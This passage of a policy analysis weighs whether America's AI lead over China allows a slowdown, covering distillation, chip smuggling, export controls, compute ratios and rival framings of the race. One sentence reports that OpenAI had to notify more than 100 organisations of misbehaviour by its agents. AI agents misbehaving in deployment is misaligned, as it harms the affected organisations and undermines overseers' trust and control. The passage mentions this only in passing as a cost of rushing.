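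Chinese commentary gives some support to both. TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* attributes China's earlier catch-up to engineering as well as distillation. It argues that, as distillation becomes harder, China needs its own research process in which AI helps improve AI.

The accusations also concern particular companies. *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, whose author visited most of China's leading laboratories, objects that people have turned a charge against three of them into a claim about the whole country. China's position depends on its best model, so a single strong laboratory that didn't rely on distillation could keep the country close even if American companies blocked all the others from distilling.

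The November delays could have been a natural test of how much distillation matters, but BFM.ru's *Reuters* (2026) also attributes them to the limits on chips. Even if the delays continue, it will be hard to tell whether distillation or the chip limits mattered more.

### Foreign chips and Chinese engineering

Chinese developers also depend on foreign chips, which they smuggle in or rent remotely, as the American think tank CNAS (2026) describes. There is good evidence of both practices. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others for diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. American export law at the time covered chip sales but not remote use.

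There is also evidence of independent progress. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping Up With the GPTs*, the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu together spent less than a tenth as much on computing power in one year as Anthropic did, and stayed in the race partly by using that power more efficiently. The analysts Osmonbekov cites also credit efficiency. DeepSeek's staff, trained largely in China, is further evidence of independent progress.

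Borrowing also goes in both directions. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. This makes American products partly dependent on China, but the American frontier probably isn't, because the best models come from companies that train their own.

Figures from Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, allow a rough estimate of the dependent share. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. By itself, the Chinese laboratory would then progress at 1 / 1.9, or 53 percent, of the American speed. But China's lag has shown no steady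 trend since 2023, so Chinese companies have roughly kept pace, and the other 47 percent must come from outside their own research.

Some of it surely comes from distillation, but some comes from Chinese efficiency, and some from published research that would remain available in a slowdown. If all 47 percent slowed with American progress, a seven-month lead would provide about 13 months of extra time. If a more realistic 20 to 30 percent did, the lead would provide 9 to 10 months. These figures could easily be wrong, because the gap in computing power has changed since 2023 and nobody knows exactly how it affects the speed of research. Still, they suggest that a slowdown with no new restrictions on China would probably provide less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

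### A lead measured in computing power

Parrack is more optimistic that America has room to slow down. Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its lead of about nine to one in computing power, which is worth several years, rather than the few months between American and Chinese models. Under the proposal, companies would limit the computing power they use for research while continuing to sell AI. An American laboratory that used 29 percent of its computing power (1 / 3.5) for research could match a Chinese counterpart that used all of its own, and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

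Parrack adds that a slowdown may have fewer drawbacks than it appears to, because rushing has drawbacks too. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A slower pace could also give laboratories time to protect themselves against spies, which matters because China could wipe out much of the American lead overnight by stealing a model.

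America's advantage in computing power is nine to one when countries are compared, but 3.5 to one when leading laboratories are compared. The national advantage is spread over many American companies and their customers, and no laboratory controls it. Parrack considers whether China might pool its computing power while America couldn't. If China's leading laboratory has less than 29 percent of the country's total, a fully pooled Chinese project would have more computing power than any single American laboratory. American companies might then have to combine their resources as well as coordinate their speed.

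Duplication between companies also affects Parrack's estimate for deployment. If China put half its computing power into research and one American laboratory matched it, the United States would have 8.5 units left for deployment to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. If three competing laboratories each matched it separately, the figure would drop to 15. That is still a huge advantage, so duplication weakens Parrack's case for deployment much less than the case for research.

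### Export controls and Anthropic's interest in them

Export controls could make a slowdown safer by slowing China's progress too. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act for this purpose. Anthropic argued in its May paper that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, closing access to foreign data centres and curbing distillation. Without these measures, it expected Chinese models to be only a few months behind in 2028, which it called "neck-and-neck".

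A lead of 12 to 24 months would provide the extra year or two even if Chinese progress were completely independent. The May paper and the September essay therefore complement each other, since the controls would lengthen the lead and the slowdown would use it up. But Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. The paper has much stronger evidence that Chinese companies lack chips, because executives at leading Chinese laboratories say the same.

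CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues that controls can only delay China, which will probably reach advanced AI "within a handful of years". A delay of that length could allow a temporary slowdown but not a permanent lead.

Anthropic would also benefit commercially from these policies. Chinese companies sell cheaper models that compete with Claude, and the controls would hold them back. Rules against distillation would protect Anthropic's product, while the paper's request for more exports of American AI could bring it customers. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire called export controls a "rhetorical cudgel" that Anthropic uses to entrench its position, and accused the company of wanting to restrict open-source AI broadly. The paper warns that open-weight models are easy to misuse, but its policy requests concern chips, distillation and exports.

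Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but the argument leaves out competition between American companies. The paper warns that close competition with China would push companies to release models with less testing. A two-year lead over China would remove that pressure, but Anthropic would still face pressure from OpenAI, which caught up with it in eight days in November.

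Controls may also make it harder to reach an agreement with China. The Chinese experts Qi quotes think that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both aim to contain China. A government that believes this has little reason to limit its own companies. Anthropic, by contrast, expects China to be more willing to talk when America has a large lead. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments can therefore cooperate to some extent while controls are in force, though a hotline is a much smaller commitment for China than a limit on its progress would be.

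## Competing accounts of the race and the units they rely on

Supporters and opponents of a slowdown mostly assume that the United States is racing China and is ahead. Others think that China has caught up, that the race is mainly among American companies, or that there is no single race. These four accounts often describe different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### A lead to protect, or a lead already gone

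In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) argues for protecting America's lead. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that this lead is "neither inevitable nor permanent" and that the leading country will shape the century's global order. He said China invests heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and "meaningfully lags only on compute". He therefore considers access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. He also warned that America could lead in models and still "lose the marathon" if its companies and government were slow to use them.

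White House adviser Michael Kratsios told senators something similar, according to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025). He said the American lead was "comfortable" in 2020, but by 2024 the gap had begun to "close significantly".

People who think China has caught up usually cite rankings of the best models, as Axios did with Kimi K3. Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society who has worked on technology in both countries for 35 years, makes a broader case in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He estimates that the gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to 2–3 months. He writes that Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 were "within a few percent" of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. In April, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese.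 Graylin also considers two Chinese video generators significantly better than OpenAI's and Google's.

Even by Graylin's estimate, China is two to three months behind. The OpenRouter ranking partly reflects low prices, and it leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further in November 2025 and said that China was "going to win the AI race". He soon revised this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind", according to congressional testimony published by the think tank FDD (2026). In response, the testimony argues that a shortage of chips is the main thing preventing China from overtaking America. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question, because some people argue that America may as well sell Nvidia's chips to China if China will soon make its own.

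### Companies racing one another, or several contests

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, argues in the Wire China article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is real but mainly American. The headline continues "but U.S. companies are", and the article calls the idea of an escalating US-China race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". In a book chapter quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that this narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

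His concern goes back to *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), in which Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They described both companies' research groups and states such as China as competitors.

*The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, rejects the idea of a single race. He sees the competition between the United States and China "fragmenting across many domains", including models, computing infrastructure, global standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in some of these areas. An earlier piece by Kahl and Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counted at least five races between the two countries.

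Graylin also holds this view, comparing AI to a race with no finish line but many medals. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) further argue that the supposed race with China "isn't worth running".

*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes two contests. For the United States and China, AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post". Other countries can adapt open models cheaply, so they compete for better terms of dependence on foreign technology rather than for the frontier.

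| Account | Holders | Unit | Indicator | Assumed finish line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States has a lead to protect | Chhabra | Country | Chips and computing power | Powerful AI and a lasting advantage from it |
| China has drawn level | Axios, Graylin | Each country's best model | Rankings, prices, usage | None, since rankings keep changing |
| The race is mainly among American companies | Ó hÉigeartaigh | Firm | Stated aims and investment | AGI |
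| There are several contests | Kahl, Späth, Graylin | Country, within each layer or subdomain | A different one for each contest | None for Kahl and Graylin, first place at the frontier for Späth |

### A narrow gap in models and a wide one in chips

Chhabra and Graylin mostly agree about how far ahead America is when they discuss the same unit, although their overall accounts seem to conflict. Both describe a short American lead in the best models. Chhabra says Chinese laboratories use distillation to stay "right on our heels", and Graylin says they are two to three months behind. On computing power, Chhabra says America is far ahead, and Graylin agrees that China's build-out is only a fraction of America's.

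Kahl writes in a single essay that American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent, but that the difference between the best models is "already marginal" for many everyday uses.

The two also measure the chip lead differently. Chhabra says the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies make about a hundred times as many of them. Multiplying these figures gives a ratio of about 400 to 1, while Kahl's shares give 7 to 1. Chhabra compares the chips each country designs, while Kahl compares the computing power each country's firms control. Chinese firms also use foreign chips, so they are much further behind in supplying their own chips than in computing power.

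One of the two remaining disagreements is about the size of the lag. In spring 2026, CAISI and Epoch AI put it at about eight months, far more than Graylin's estimate. All three compare the countries' best models, so better tests could settle this disagreement.

The other disagreement is about whether export controls preserve the lead. Graylin points out that the gap between models narrowed as the controls tightened. Chhabra replies, in effect, that we should ask where the competition would be without them. Graylin's observation doesn't rule out that China would have caught up faster with more chips. But the controls might also have pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient, as Graylin believes. The delays to Chinese models in November slightly support Chhabra's view, although American companies had also become better at blocking distillation.

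### Does China want general AI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's headline compares a country with companies. Much of the evidence about China concerns its government, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes it in most detail. The article draws on a paper that its writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it isn't independent support for his view, but the facts are useful:

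- China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence.
- The five-year plan from March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".
- China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.
- The government has not moved to pool the country's computing power, as a large state project would require.

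If we compare companies with companies, the contrast is weaker. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's main objective. Transformer replies that Chinese companies invest far less, comparing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu raised with the $13 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small example. Alibaba alone planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, although much of that will go to ordinary cloud services. Some Chinese companies seem to be pursuing AGI, but with fewer resources than their American rivals.

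The contrast is also weaker between governments. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as Transformer reports. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government set on reaching AGI first would be unlikely to do.

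Chhabra's view of Beijing doesn't depend on AGI either. He says the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies and supply chains. The party could want to dominate chips, robots and minerals even if it had little interest in AGI, so he and Ó hÉigeartaigh could both be right about China's present aims.

They could still disagree about what Beijing would do if it came to believe AGI was close. Public plans are weak evidence, because a government could keep an AGI project secret. The lack of pooled computing power is better evidence, but only against a state project. American companies are racing without a state project, and Chinese companies could too.

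American behaviour may also affect the answer. The White House published its AI Action Plan shortly before a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai, and the plan's first line says that the United States is racing for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues worry that American talk of a race could help start one in this way.

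Graylin describes American and Chinese aims with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. He thinks America is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares by spreading ordinary AI through its economy. The comparison is weak in one respect, because American companies may not need China's help to build superintelligence. They are more likely to need that help to make sure everyone builds it safely. The game also treats each country as one hunter, although in America companies make most of the decisions about what to build.

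### Would first place last?

Accounts that use the same unit can still disagree about whether a lead brings a lasting advantage. Graylin and Späth both compare the United States with China, but Graylin sees no finish line, while Späth thinks being second is a "compounding strategic loss".

Amadori and colleagues call the argument for a lasting advantage the dominance doctrine, and explain it in three steps. First, AI takes over most AI research, so progress accelerates and the leader pulls away. Next, the leader uses its AI to develop decisive new weapons and defences. Finally, it uses these to stop all rival AI programmes, by threat or force. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom they quote, thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

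The first step depends partly on whether one measures the lead in ECI points or in months. Suppose China follows the same path as America, seven months later. At the usual 14 ECI points a year, it is about 8 points behind. If self-improving AI made progress four times as fast in both countries, the gap would eventually grow to about 33 points, but China would still be seven months behind. Self-improvement alone therefore makes each month of the lead worth more points without adding any months. The lead would also grow in months only if something, such as a lack of chips, stopped China from following at the same speed.

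So if China can follow, a lasting advantage depends on what the leader can do with those months. The political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Others cited there expect spies to erase any lead. Graylin notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and that America did not use that time to destroy the Soviet programme.

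Graylin also thinks armies adopt AI too slowly to benefit from a short lead. The US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for sensitive work, and reports suggest it planned its recent operations in Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude. On that schedule, a seven-month lead could be gone before the military used the model. But a government that believed it had a decisive weapon might skip certification.

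Some of Graylin's other evidence is about companies rather than countries. He cites data from the coding tool Cursor, where the most popular model changed almost every month in 2025, and notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Anthropic's Mythos at hacking. Both examples show that one company's lead can be short. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so the second is not evidence of how long America's lead will last. First place on the ECI had changed companies eleven times by November 2026, and every company that held it was American.

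Späth writes that open models now catch up with closed ones within three to six months, partly through distillation, and that this keeps advanced AI within reach of smaller countries. But China can catch up in the same way, so it isn't clear why its losses from being second should compound. Späth does warn that the pattern is not a "structural law". If companies learned to prevent distillation, second place could become much worse.

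Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is racing, but in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he considers it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. His disagreement with Chhabra is therefore more about who is racing than about whether winning would matter.

### What counts as winning

Even people who want the same country to win the AI race can disagree about what winning means. According to Transformer, David Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, selling Nvidia chips to China can help America win. Chhabra thinks that "America should not power China’s AI stack", and he warned senators against allowing exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200. President Trump allowed H200 sales to approved Chinese customers later that month. A better measurement of America's lead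 couldn't have settled this dispute, because Sacks and Chhabra wanted America to be ahead in different things.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that people long spoke of an AI race without saying whether they meant a race for world domination or ordinary economic competition. The difference matters for safety because losing an economic competition is less final, which means lower enmity in the race models described earlier.

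Some pressure remains even if the race has no finish line. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and sees no "shiny medal for first place". He still wants America to "win the AI future" by building more power stations, reviving manufacturing and getting companies and workers to use AI. This goal creates pressure to deploy AI widely, which can also lead to haste, but it gives a laboratory less reason to shorten the tests on its most powerful model.

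### From a national rivalry to one company's speed

Many arguments about the race begin with countries and end with companies. Chhabra describes three areas of competition between the United States and China, and then says that each is critical to keeping American frontier developers "dominant". Transformer gives several older and more commercial examples:

- In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".
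- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan, and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

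Some of these arguments are weaker than others. SB 1047 would have applied to many companies, so it could in principle have slowed the whole American frontier. To show that it would have put China ahead, its opponents needed to estimate how many months the tests would take and compare that with America's lead. A single company that says it can't slow down because of China has to show instead that America's lead depends on that company.

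Based on ECI scores from September 2026, America's lead over China would have shrunk from 5.2 points to 4.4 without Anthropic, a loss of about three weeks of progress. The lead would not have changed without OpenAI or Meta, and it would have disappeared only without both Anthropic and OpenAI. The rivalry with China was therefore a reason for the two companies not to stop together for long, but a poor reason for either to refuse a short pause alone.

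This check uses released models, and a company's unreleased work could matter more. It also supports one defence of moving from countries to companies, that a country's frontier is only as good as its best firm's model. If one American company were many months ahead of all the others, slowing it down would delay the country by nearly as much as it delayed the company.

The other defence is that governments can direct companies. Chhabra says Chinese security laws can compel firms to share data and work with the army, so a Chinese company's model could become a government asset. Anthropic applies this reasoning to its own customers, assigning them to countries by ownership instead of location. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are headquartered in China or another restricted region.

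People who study China differ on how closely Beijing steers AI. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, Hass (2026) contrasts private investment in America with state planning in China. Graylin describes Chinese laboratories as fierce commercial rivals and says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. But he accepts that the Chinese state can direct companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake.

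After Washington allowed sales of H200 chips, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying them, and when Graylin wrote, Nvidia had apparently sold none. Beijing clearly could control its companies, but it used that control in a way that reduced their computing power, probably because it wanted them to rely on Chinese chips. It is also much easier for a government to make a company hand over a model than to make it invent a better one. The defence is therefore stronger for the military use of existing models than for how quickly companies develop new ones.

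The US government would have to direct companies that own most of the relevant hardware. Späth reports that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, and concludes that governments must negotiate with these companies as well as with rival states. If the government can direct them, it can treat their lead over China as its own, but it can also make Anthropic and OpenAI slow down together. If it can't, a company that cites China to justify its speed is still competing mainly with other American companies.
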